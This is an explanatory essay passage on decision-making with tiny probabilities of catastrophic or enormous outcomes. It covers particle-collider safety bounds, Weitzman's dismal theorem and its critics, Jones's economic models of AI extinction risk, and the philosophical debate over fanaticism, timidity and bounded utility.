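|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 |

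The committee that reviewed RHIC had a good reason to prefer the lower rows. It noted that the assumptions needed to escape the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. A mistake about exploding stars would remove some evidence of safety, but a disaster would still require all four conditions to be true. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. But they may not be independent, because a single mistake about how quarks behave could affect several of them.

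Since nobody can measure this number, adding independent arguments is a better way to reduce the risk. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The layers of CERN's safety case about black holes come closer to this than a single long calculation does, although they rely on some of the same physics.

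Ord and his co-authors argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of answer to Pascal's mugger because the mugger's numbers are so large. It works better for pencils, where only billions of lives are at stake. It doesn't cover a collider, because physicists can describe how a collision might cause a disaster but not how leaving the machine off might cause one.

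### What regulators accept

Regulators routinely decide which risks are too small to need further action. Kent cites the limits that the UK's National Radiological Protection Board set in 1992 for solid nuclear waste. The risk of serious harm to the most exposed group had to be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep looking for reductions until it was below 1 in a million. Kent supposes that a typical accident would kill about five people, so the lower limit corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. A disaster that killed all six billion people would have the same expected deaths if its probability were roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The exploding-stars bound for RHIC, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is about two million times higher.

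Kent's limit gets stricter as the number of possible deaths grows, unlike a rule that treats every probability below a fixed threshold as zero. If future people count, the limit would fall to about 10⁻²² a year, because he estimates that the Earth could support another 10¹⁷ lives. A regulator who has been too lenient about nuclear waste can count the illnesses and tighten the rules, but nobody would be left to do this after a strangelet disaster. We learn little from the fact that RHIC and the LHC have run without destroying the Earth, since that was by far the most likely result even if the risk was one in a million.

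Kent's limit may be impossible to meet. If a safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, keeping the total risk to 10⁻¹⁵ requires P(X|not A) to be below 10⁻¹², and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for new physics. Kent thinks it is too early to give up, because more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the bounds for RHIC considerably. He also wants people with no stake in an experiment to help agree on an acceptable risk well in advance.

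Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an easier standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. The exploding-stars bound narrowly fails even this test. Kent doesn't think a natural danger justifies adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

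His limit also leaves out the benefits of the research. He concedes that a collider might contribute to a discovery that saves an enormous number of lives, and that the chance of this might not be much smaller than 10⁻¹⁵. Someone who decides by expected utility would have to weigh that chance against the chance of an undiscovered flaw in the safety argument, without a reliable way to estimate either.

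## Climate catastrophe and an expected loss with no limit

Kent multiplied the risk from a collider by the number of people it might kill, which was fixed, but many economic models of climate change put no limit on the loss. In these models, losing a little more income does ever greater harm as people approach having nothing, so a bad enough disaster can add a large expected loss even when it is extremely unlikely. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this can make the cost of uncertainty about the future infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

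He worried about warming far beyond the usual forecasts. From 22 published studies, plus an allowance for gases that warming would release from soils and the seabed, he estimated that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude", but the theorem depends on people not knowing how wide the range of possible outcomes is, rather than on these figures.

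### What one sure unit is worth

Let C be what people consume in a year after subtracting damage from the climate, with today's level set at 1. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a person feels the same about a gamble on a given share of their consumption however rich they are. The utility function is

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η)

where η (eta) measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. The value of a little extra consumption, called marginal utility, is the slope of this curve, C^(−η). With η = 2, a typical choice, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as today if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

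Weitzman asks how much consumption people should give up now for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in about two centuries. Before any discount for the delay, the answer is the average of C^(−2) over everything that might happen by then. If y is the natural logarithm of C, then C^(−2) becomes e^(−2y), which is easier to work with.

Suppose that y follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a known standard deviation s. Its probability density is proportional to e^(−y²/2s²), so each outcome contributes an amount proportional to

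e^(−2y) × e^(−y²/2s²)

As y becomes very negative, the first factor grows very large, but the second has a square in its exponent and shrinks faster, so the total is finite. Completing the square gives an average of e^(2s²). If s is 0.5, people should give up about 1.65 units today for one sure unit later.

### Why limited data make the answer infinite

Nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from data. Weitzman treats each observation as something like the result of one scientific or economic study. On a bell curve, the probability density of an observation is proportional to 1/s times an exponential factor that approaches 1 as s grows. Each observation therefore makes a very large s less likely only by a factor of about 1/s. After n observations, the weight on large values of s falls like 1/sⁿ. Weitzman's prior multiplies this weight by 1/sᵏ, where k can be any fixed number.

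Take ten observations and k = 2, so that the weight falls like 1/s¹². The last column shows how much each value of s contributes to the average, up to a constant:

| s | Price of a sure unit if s were known | Relative weight on s | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 0.0002 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 66 million | 0.000002 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁷⁴ |

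The products grow without limit, so the price of a sure unit is infinite. With more data, the products still grow without limit, but the growth starts at a larger s. With 110 observations, the product is about 10⁻²⁵ at s = 10, but more than 10²⁰¹ at s = 20.

Averaging bell curves over an unknown s gives a Student's t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a very negative y now shrinks only as a power of |y|, while marginal utility still grows exponentially. With η = 2, expected utility itself is minus infinity, so society would give up almost all its consumption to eliminate the risk.

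Two probability curves can give similar chances for ordinary outcomes but very different chances for extreme ones. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits a bell curve and a fat-tailed curve to the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 7 in 10 million under the bell curve and 1.4% under the fat-tailed curve, which is 20,000 times as high.

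### A value for the survival of civilisation

Weitzman didn't think anyone should pay an infinite price. To get a finite price, he set a level of consumption, D, below which people die, and gave death a utility of zero. He then chose D to match what people will pay to avoid a risk of death.

Economists measure this by the value of a statistical life. Someone who wants an extra 1% of a year's consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is valuing their life at 100 years' consumption. Call this number λ (lambda). With η = 2, the utility function becomes

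U(C) = 1 + λ − 1/C

which is λ at today's consumption and zero at D = 1/(1 + λ). If society gives up a share w of its consumption to remove a probability q of extinction, it breaks even when 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ. Solving this gives

w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

For a 0.5% chance of extinction:

| Value of survival, λ | Lowest consumption, as a share of today's | Share of consumption worth giving up |
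|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Studies of how people trade money against ordinary risks suggest a λ of very roughly 100. But Weitzman needs the value per person of civilisation, or perhaps of life on Earth, which he thinks is much higher. Nobody has measured that value, and it determines whether climate policy is very expensive or uses up nearly everything.

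### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, built DICE, probably the best-known economic model of climate change. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft that preceded his 2011 article on the subject, Nordhaus first objects to Weitzman's utility function. Suppose an asteroid might reduce consumption to zero and $10 trillion would deflect it. If the function has no floor, spending the money raises expected utility even if the probability is 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus thinks real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is extremely expensive.

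Nordhaus also argues that a fat tail doesn't always make expected marginal utility infinite. If the chance of consumption falling below c shrinks like cᵃ as c approaches zero, expected marginal utility is finite only when a is greater than η. To find a realistic value of a, he examined economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many of them caused by wars. He estimated 4.2 for declines of more than about 15%, but only 2.4 for those of more than 70%.

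Both numbers are above 2, so the sum converges with η = 2. With η = 3 it would not converge for the worst declines. (Nordhaus's draft sets the threshold at a + 1, but that applies to the exponent of a probability density, and he plots cumulative probabilities.) The estimate of 2.4 is very uncertain, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A collapsing country can import food or receive aid, which the whole world could not do.

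Nordhaus then looks for a physical limit on warming. Antarctic ice cores show that temperature and carbon dioxide have moved together over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this link exaggerates how much warming the gas causes. He therefore treats it as an upper bound and suggests ruling out more than about 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, which would cut off the tail of the temperature distribution. But Weitzman had already allowed for a maximum temperature, and replied that nobody knows how bad life would be near it. He cites research suggesting that after 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places that at times became too hot to survive outdoors.

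His objection about policy is the most damaging. The theorem doesn't include a decision. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect which policy society chooses. And if the expected loss is infinite both with and without cuts in emissions, society can't use an expected-utility calculation to choose between them, just as the agent in de Blanc's theorem couldn't rank its options.

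Even when a sure unit of future consumption has an infinite price, it can be best to spend only part of today's consumption on it. Suppose that future consumption will equal today's, except for a 1% chance that it will be zero, and that people can store goods that would survive the disaster. With η = 2, the first bit stored is worth an unlimited amount, but the next is worth much less. The best amount to store is about 13% of today's consumption.

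### Pindyck's cap, and Weitzman's reply

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010, published in a journal in 2011), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck accepts that the tail may be fat but puts a limit on marginal utility. He agrees that an extra unit of consumption is worth a great deal to somebody who is starving, but argues that its value is "very large" rather than infinite.

In his example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T), a loss of 91% at 10°C. With η = 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, and lets marginal utility stop rising at some temperature. His formulas give these averages:

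| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If marginal utility stops rising before warming reaches about 10°C, the thin tail justifies spending more than the fat one does, because it makes moderate warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that the thickness of the tail does not by itself determine how much to spend.

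This is correct, but his examples cap marginal utility at a low level. At 10°C, an extra unit of consumption is worth 121 times what it is worth today. Even the ordinary value of a statistical life, λ = 100, implies that this multiple can rise to 101², or about 10,200. In Pindyck's formula, marginal utility would then have to keep rising until T = 100, where consumption falls to 1% of today's level, though nobody expects that temperature. Average marginal utility is then 63 with the fat tail, nearly five times the 13 with the thin tail. If survival is worth anything like what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death, the fat tail matters a lot.

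Weitzman makes a similar point in his 2011 reply, where he calls infinity "a side show". Anyone can remove it by limiting the utility function or cutting off the distribution, but the answer then depends on where they put the limit. In his deliberately naive example, a life is worth 200 years' income and there is a 1 in 20 chance of a disaster that kills everyone, so avoiding that risk is worth ten years' income per person. People can't pay that in one year, and the formula above converts it to 91% of a year's consumption.

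He also thinks the standard models hide the problem. DICE's damage formula puts the loss from 10°C of warming at 19% of output, though Nordhaus never meant it for such temperatures. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for 200 years, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9% a year. Critics still make this complaint about Nordhaus's approach. The Intercept quotes the economists Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor, who call such models "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk".

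### What the theorem counts against

Whether the expected loss is infinite depends on the utility function, so an infinite loss does not by itself refute expected utility theory. If the utility of consumption C is −e^(−C), an extra unit never adds more than 1 to utility, even for somebody with nothing, and the price of a guaranteed unit is finite whatever the probability distribution. The dismal theorem resembles the St Petersburg game with losses in place of prizes, where the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Economists chose utility functions with constant relative risk aversion largely because they make the algebra easy, and they fit ordinary changes in income reasonably well, but neither fact is much reason to trust them when consumption has fallen by 99.9%.

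Weitzman's complaint about robustness is harder to answer. A bounded utility function makes the expected loss finite, but the result is still unreliable because people have to choose a value for civilisation, λ, and estimate the probability of events that have never happened. Expected utility can still be the right standard here, but a single number calculated with it will mostly reflect the choice of λ. Weitzman wanted economists to show how much their results change under different assumptions, and to admit it when they change a lot.

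### The same tools applied to AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a similar utility function in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long society should keep using it before stopping for good. Like Weitzman, he gives death a utility of zero and uses the value of life to set the rest of the function. A year of life is worth about six years' consumption at today's income.

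Using AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% and costs a 1% chance of losing everything. It is worth continuing until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because 1% of ten is 10%. How soon that happens depends on η:

| η | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
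| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

People with η = 2 soon have most of what they want and become unwilling to risk their lives for more. The difference grows if AI offers infinite consumption in a single gamble. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so it justifies accepting any risk short of certain death. With η = 2 and Jones's value of life, today's utility is 6 and the maximum is 7, so the largest acceptable risk is one in seven.

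These growth and risk figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Jones also finds that people with a high η will accept much more danger if AI would help them live longer, because they are then risking years of life to gain years of life. Anyone using the model therefore needs to know what AI will do for medicine as well as how dangerous it is.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future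 generations are given no weight.

The calculation's weak point, which Jones acknowledges, is that it depends on the spending being effective. Spending 5% of GDP for twenty years costs a year's GDP. If that reduced a 1% risk by only a tenth, the reduction would be worth about $10,000 per person, far less than it cost. Economists have decades of evidence on what people will pay for safety, but almost none on how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI.

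### Precaution against catastrophe

When nobody can estimate the probabilities well, a regulator may want a rule that relies on them less. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, defends one called the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under its mildest version, regulators count the expected harm of even very unlikely catastrophes. Under a stronger version, they pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If regulators can't assign probabilities at all, Sunstein thinks it can sometimes make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin.

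Weitzman describes his theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle", but he worries that taking it too literally would freeze all progress. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, including pandemics and nuclear terrorism, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. Together they would require 120% of GDP, which is impossible, so society has to decide which dangers to reduce and by how much.

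Precautions can also cause catastrophes, as when a government starts a war because an enemy might someday use a terrible weapon. Sunstein himself uses this argument against broader versions of the precautionary principle, which he says forbid every option, including doing nothing. Weitzman likewise says that the fat tails of proposed solutions to climate change have to be weighed against the fat tail of climate change itself. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might prevent extreme warming, but it could also disrupt rainfall that billions of people depend on. A rule against any option with a catastrophic worst case would forbid both reflecting sunlight and not reflecting it. Maximin would pick the option with the slightly less terrible worst case, even if that disaster was a thousand times more likely. To take that difference into account, the regulator has to estimate how likely each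 disaster is.

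## Trading a sure good for ever smaller chances of ever greater ones

A limit on utility removes Weitzman's infinite loss and gives people a reason to refuse Pascal's mugger. But someone with such a limit will also turn down some offers that look much too good to refuse. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this problem arises for every way of ranking gambles, so giving up expected utility doesn't solve it.

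In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. The person makes 50,000 trades within an hour and dies that night.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
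|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

In Cowen's game, people had an obvious reason to stop, since every round had a 49% chance of destroying the world. Here each trade lowers the chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points and makes the prize ten times as long, so the expected number of years grows by a factor of 9.99 every time. Yet after 10,000 trades, the person has swapped a guaranteed year for a 1 in 22,000 chance of a far longer prize.

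### Three ways out

Beckstead and Thomas set out three possible responses:

- Recklessness: accept every trade. For any sure good and any chance above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- Timidity: refuse some trade. At some point, a tiny drop in the chance of a prize matters more than any increase in its size.
- Non-transitivity: hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

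These three responses are the only ones possible. If a person isn't timid, the devil can always find a prize that makes up for a slightly lower chance, and he can repeat this until the chance is as small as he likes. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, and the person is reckless. This argument doesn't involve multiplying probabilities by values, so it applies just as much to people who choose by intuition.

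Non-transitivity fits how most people feel about the tickets, and the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that moral betterness isn't always transitive. But it leaves people open to the same trick that worked on the customer who kept swapping pizza slices. Somebody who prefers the first ticket to the last will pay a penny to swap back, and can then make all 50,000 trades again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this response, though they grant that the problems with the other two responses are a reason to take it more seriously.

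An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if their utility has no upper limit and timid if it does. Suppose n years of happy life have a utility of n/(n + 50), the formula we used for the cautious rescuer. This person accepts five trades, which give them a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. They refuse the sixth, and would refuse it even if the devil offered 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, because 100,000 years are already worth more than 99.9% of the maximum.

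### What timid people have to refuse

That refusal may not sound so bad, since 100,000 happy years are a lot to risk. Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a case in which the original prize is unlikely anyway. A raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 people. The prize is then changed so that 99 wins in 100 save 10,000 people and the other one saves 999, which is surely an improvement. A second, similar change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody.

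A timid person who prefers the original ticket to this one has to reject at least one of the changes. Suppose their utility function is n/(n + 5), which gives the original ticket an expected utility of 0.0995 and the final one 0.099. The first change they reject is the sixth, which raises the usual prize from 100 million lives to a billion, because one win in a hundred would then save 994 people instead of 995.

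Timid people's choices can also depend on strangers whom they cannot affect. The next example uses our cautious rescuer's formula, n/(n + 50), with n as the number of happy people in the whole universe. A large plan has a 50% chance of creating a trillion happy lives here. A small plan has a 0.005% chance of creating a million. There may also be a million people in a distant galaxy, and they exist in exactly those cases where the large plan would work:

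| | 50% chance | 0.005% chance | 49.995% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the distant galaxy | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Lives the large plan creates | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Lives the small plan creates | 0 | 1 million | 0 |

If the galaxy were certainly empty, the large plan would be about 10,000 times better. But when the galaxy may be inhabited, the large plan has an expected utility of 0.5 and the small plan has 0.500025. When the large plan works, the universe already contains a million people, enough to bring utility close to its maximum, so another trillion add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory implies a ranking like this in some case, even when the better-looking plan creates a trillion times as many lives and is a trillion times as likely to work.

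The link between the galaxy and the plan is contrived, but a bound on value causes a simpler version of the problem that doesn't need this link. If people in remote galaxies had already lived enough wonderful lives, the bound would imply that lifting hundreds of millions of people on Earth out of extreme poverty hardly matters. A defender of the bound could count distant lives for less, but this only helps if distance really makes a life less important, and the same problem would arise from the lives of people nearby whom the choice doesn't affect.

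A bound also doesn't always stop people from favoring long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was equally good, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of misery. If the records are right, the world's value is already near the bound, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. So it may be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

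### A gamble better than all its prizes

Reckless people face a different problem with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes. For any prize, recklessness implies that there is a second prize so good that a 1/2 chance of it beats the first for certain, a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it beats the second for certain, and so on. Suppose a single ticket offers a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and smaller chances of the rest. The ticket is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of the third prize alone, which is better than having the second for certain. The same reasoning applies at every stage, so the ticket is better than having any one of its prizes for certain.

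Suppose a reckless person has two such tickets, which pay out independently. They scratch one and win. Whatever the prize, they would trade it for the unscratched ticket. They know this before they scratch either ticket, but they can't conclude that the second is better than the first, because the two are identical.

This violates the very plausible dominance principle that if an option is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other option. The reckless person can keep that principle only by rejecting one that is even harder to doubt, that an option is at least as good as another if it never turns out worse. The St Petersburg game already causes this problem for anyone with unbounded utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people who don't maximise expected utility also face it. The problem doesn't arise with bounded utility, because a ticket's expected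 utility can't exceed the utility of every prize it might win.

Reckless people are also likely to become obsessed with infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of some enormous finite prize is better than any given sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that nobody can ever achieve an infinite payoff. They could build a superb finite utopia, but would probably spend almost everything on research into infinite payoffs, and continue even as it kept failing.

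This might not change much about what people do today, because protecting civilisation is a sensible way to pursue both finite and infinite goods, but it would change their reasons. The main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give you infinite happiness, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, which is more commonly called fanaticism. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The donation might have only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed, but success would allow infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson thinks funding the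 research is better, and that it would still be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

He knows this sounds absurd, but doesn't trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. Many people also considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they don't show that it's wrong, because people who ignore a 1% risk could still be right to ignore one of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

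Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. He assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, that "better than" is transitive, and that stochastic dominance holds. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. He then adds further principles and argues that they are more plausible than rejecting fanaticism.

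One of these is that multiplying all the prizes by the same number should not change which gamble is better. Our cautious rescuer breaks this rule. They prefer a 10% chance of saving 100 people to saving one for certain, but prefer saving 100 for certain to a 10% chance of saving 10,000. Wilkinson finds this incoherent because each life adds the same value however many others there are. A defender of bounded utility can agree about the value of lives and still say that people should take fewer risks when more is at stake.

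He shows that people who keep this rule but reject fanaticism must accept a stranger conclusion. There are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that any prize at the higher probability is at least as good as any prize at the lower one, even if the first prize is barely noticeable and the second is astronomical.

### How ancient history can affect a choice

Wilkinson's strongest arguments are about the distant past. Philosophers have long objected to judging outcomes by people's average wellbeing, because whether to have a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson says that adding the same known amount of past value to every outcome should never change which option is better, a principle he calls background independence.

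Bounded utility usually conflicts with the principle that people unaffected by a choice shouldn't change which option is better. If nobody else exists, our cautious rescuer saves one person instead of taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. But if 1,000 other people have lived happily regardless of what the rescuer does, the rescuer takes the gamble.

Somebody could accept background independence and still refuse a 1% chance of any prize when the alternative is one life for certain. Wilkinson asks what happens if this person is unsure how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained. Measure that value in lives, with zero as the middle estimate. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that the true figure is within 100 of zero, and that the distribution (a Cauchy distribution) has fat tails in both directions. If the 1% chance is of saving a million people, the chances of reaching various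 totals are:

| Total value of at least | Saving one life for certain | 1% chance of saving a million |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 96.83% | 96.86% |
| −100 | 75.16% | 75.25% |
| 0 | 50.32% | 50.50% |
| 100 | 25.16% | 25.75% |
| 1,000 | 3.18% | 4.14% |

The gamble gives the total a better chance of reaching every level, including those not listed. One certain life adds so little that it rarely determines whether the total reaches a given level, while the gamble has a 1% chance of lifting the total past almost any level. By stochastic dominance, the person must therefore prefer the gamble.

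If they spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much value it contained, background independence would bring them back to their original view that the gamble isn't better, whatever they found. They already know the research would lead them to this view, but until they do the research they have to decide the opposite. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument works only if the background could be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. If there were a worst possible history, saving one life would guarantee a total at least one life better than that, and the gamble would not. The real Indus Valley had a limited population, so it can't provide the uncertainty Wilkinson needs. He admits that knowledge of the past might rule out the troublesome distributions, but he cites Tarsney, who argues that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets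 could have a similar effect, at least for gambles with a success probability of one in a billion or more.

### Russell turns the argument around

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, points out that the Indus Valley argument relies on a premise about learning, which Russell calls negative reflection. Under this premise, if one option would not be better than another no matter what you learned, then it isn't better now. Russell shows that negative reflection and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false.

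The reason is that a ticket can be better than every one of its possible prizes. Suppose two such tickets are identical except that every prize on the second is slightly larger. By stochastic dominance, the second ticket is better. But whatever prize you find when you scratch it, that prize is worth less than the first ticket, which you haven't scratched. So by negative reflection, the second ticket is not better, which is a contradiction.

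Wilkinson's premises therefore can't all be true. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance can't keep negative reflection, but an opponent with bounded utility can, either by giving up background independence or by denying that enough good far away can always make up for a loss nearby. On this point, the argument from learning counts against fanaticism more than it supports it.

Russell finds a similar fault in the argument about distant galaxies. The natural general principle behind it is separability: if one option is better than another, it should still be better when you add the same distant prospect to both. To see what goes wrong, let W be a St Petersburg game that creates happy lives, starting with 2 if the first toss lands heads. Then toss a separate bonus coin to decide what X and Y create:

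| Tosses until heads | W | X, if bonus coin is heads | Y, if bonus coin is heads | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

If the bonus coin lands tails, X and Y swap places. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, and a 1/8 chance of 7. W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8, so stochastic dominance makes it better than either. Separability then implies that two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. But the two pairs always create the same number of lives. If only the number of lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true.

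A supporter of fanaticism could apply separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This restricted version is consistent, and it still implies fanaticism under Russell's other assumptions. But the reason for believing in separability was that people we can't affect shouldn't influence our choice, and that reason applies however many outcomes a gamble has. Russell says it is hard to be confident in the restricted principle once the general one has failed, but doesn't say that it is false.

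He also repairs the Indus Valley argument by using a weaker principle about learning, which applies when there are only finitely many possible answers. Together with background independence and some other assumptions, it implies that people must be fanatical about either gains or losses. An example is the utility function −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives and a negative n represents unhappy ones. Adding one happy life to every outcome halves every utility, so adding the same number of lives to each outcome never changes their ranking. Utility can't rise above zero, which rules out fanaticism about gains. But 10 unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024, and 40 have about −1.1 trillion, so someone with this function would accept 10 unhappy lives for certain to avoid a one in a billion chance of 40.

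### Being unsure which view is right

Russell thinks every consistent position is strange and that it's too early to be confident in any of them. But someone who is undecided between them may still act recklessly. Many philosophers think people should handle uncertainty about moral theories as they handle uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas add the assumption that a person should prefer one option to another if every theory they take seriously ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. The person's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight for each. If one of those functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either.

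Even a tiny weight on an unbounded theory can keep someone trading. Suppose a dying person gives 99.9% of the weight to the bounded theory, n/(n + 50), and 0.1% to a theory that counts every extra year equally. They would stop after five trades on the bounded theory alone, but with the mixture they accept all 50,000.

They could avoid this by always acting on the theory they find most likely. But then someone who splits their confidence between the two theories would stop at 100,000 years if they were 51% confident in the bounded one, and accept every trade the devil offers if that confidence fell to 49%.

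## Rules proposed in place of expected utility

Beckstead and Thomas showed that every way of ranking gambles has a serious drawback, so a new rule for tiny chances of enormous outcomes can only replace one drawback with another. The rules are easier to compare using an example in which a rescuer can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives. The gamble saves 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 lives in expectation, so a rescuer who counts every life equally and maximises expected value takes it, despite a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of saving nobody.

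The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts unbounded value, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to expected utility theory. Each has led philosophers to propose other rules.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest proposal comes from Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the St Petersburg problem. He thought that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines several modern versions. In the simplest, the chooser picks a threshold t, drops every outcome less likely than t, and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. The value of an option is then

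Σ p·u / Σ p

where both sums cover only the outcomes that remain. People have suggested very different thresholds:

- The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, which reasonable people ignore.
- His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's risk of dying within a day, and he thought it would keep nobody awake.
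- The philosopher Bradley Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, based on the chance of a fair coin landing tails some fifty times in a row.

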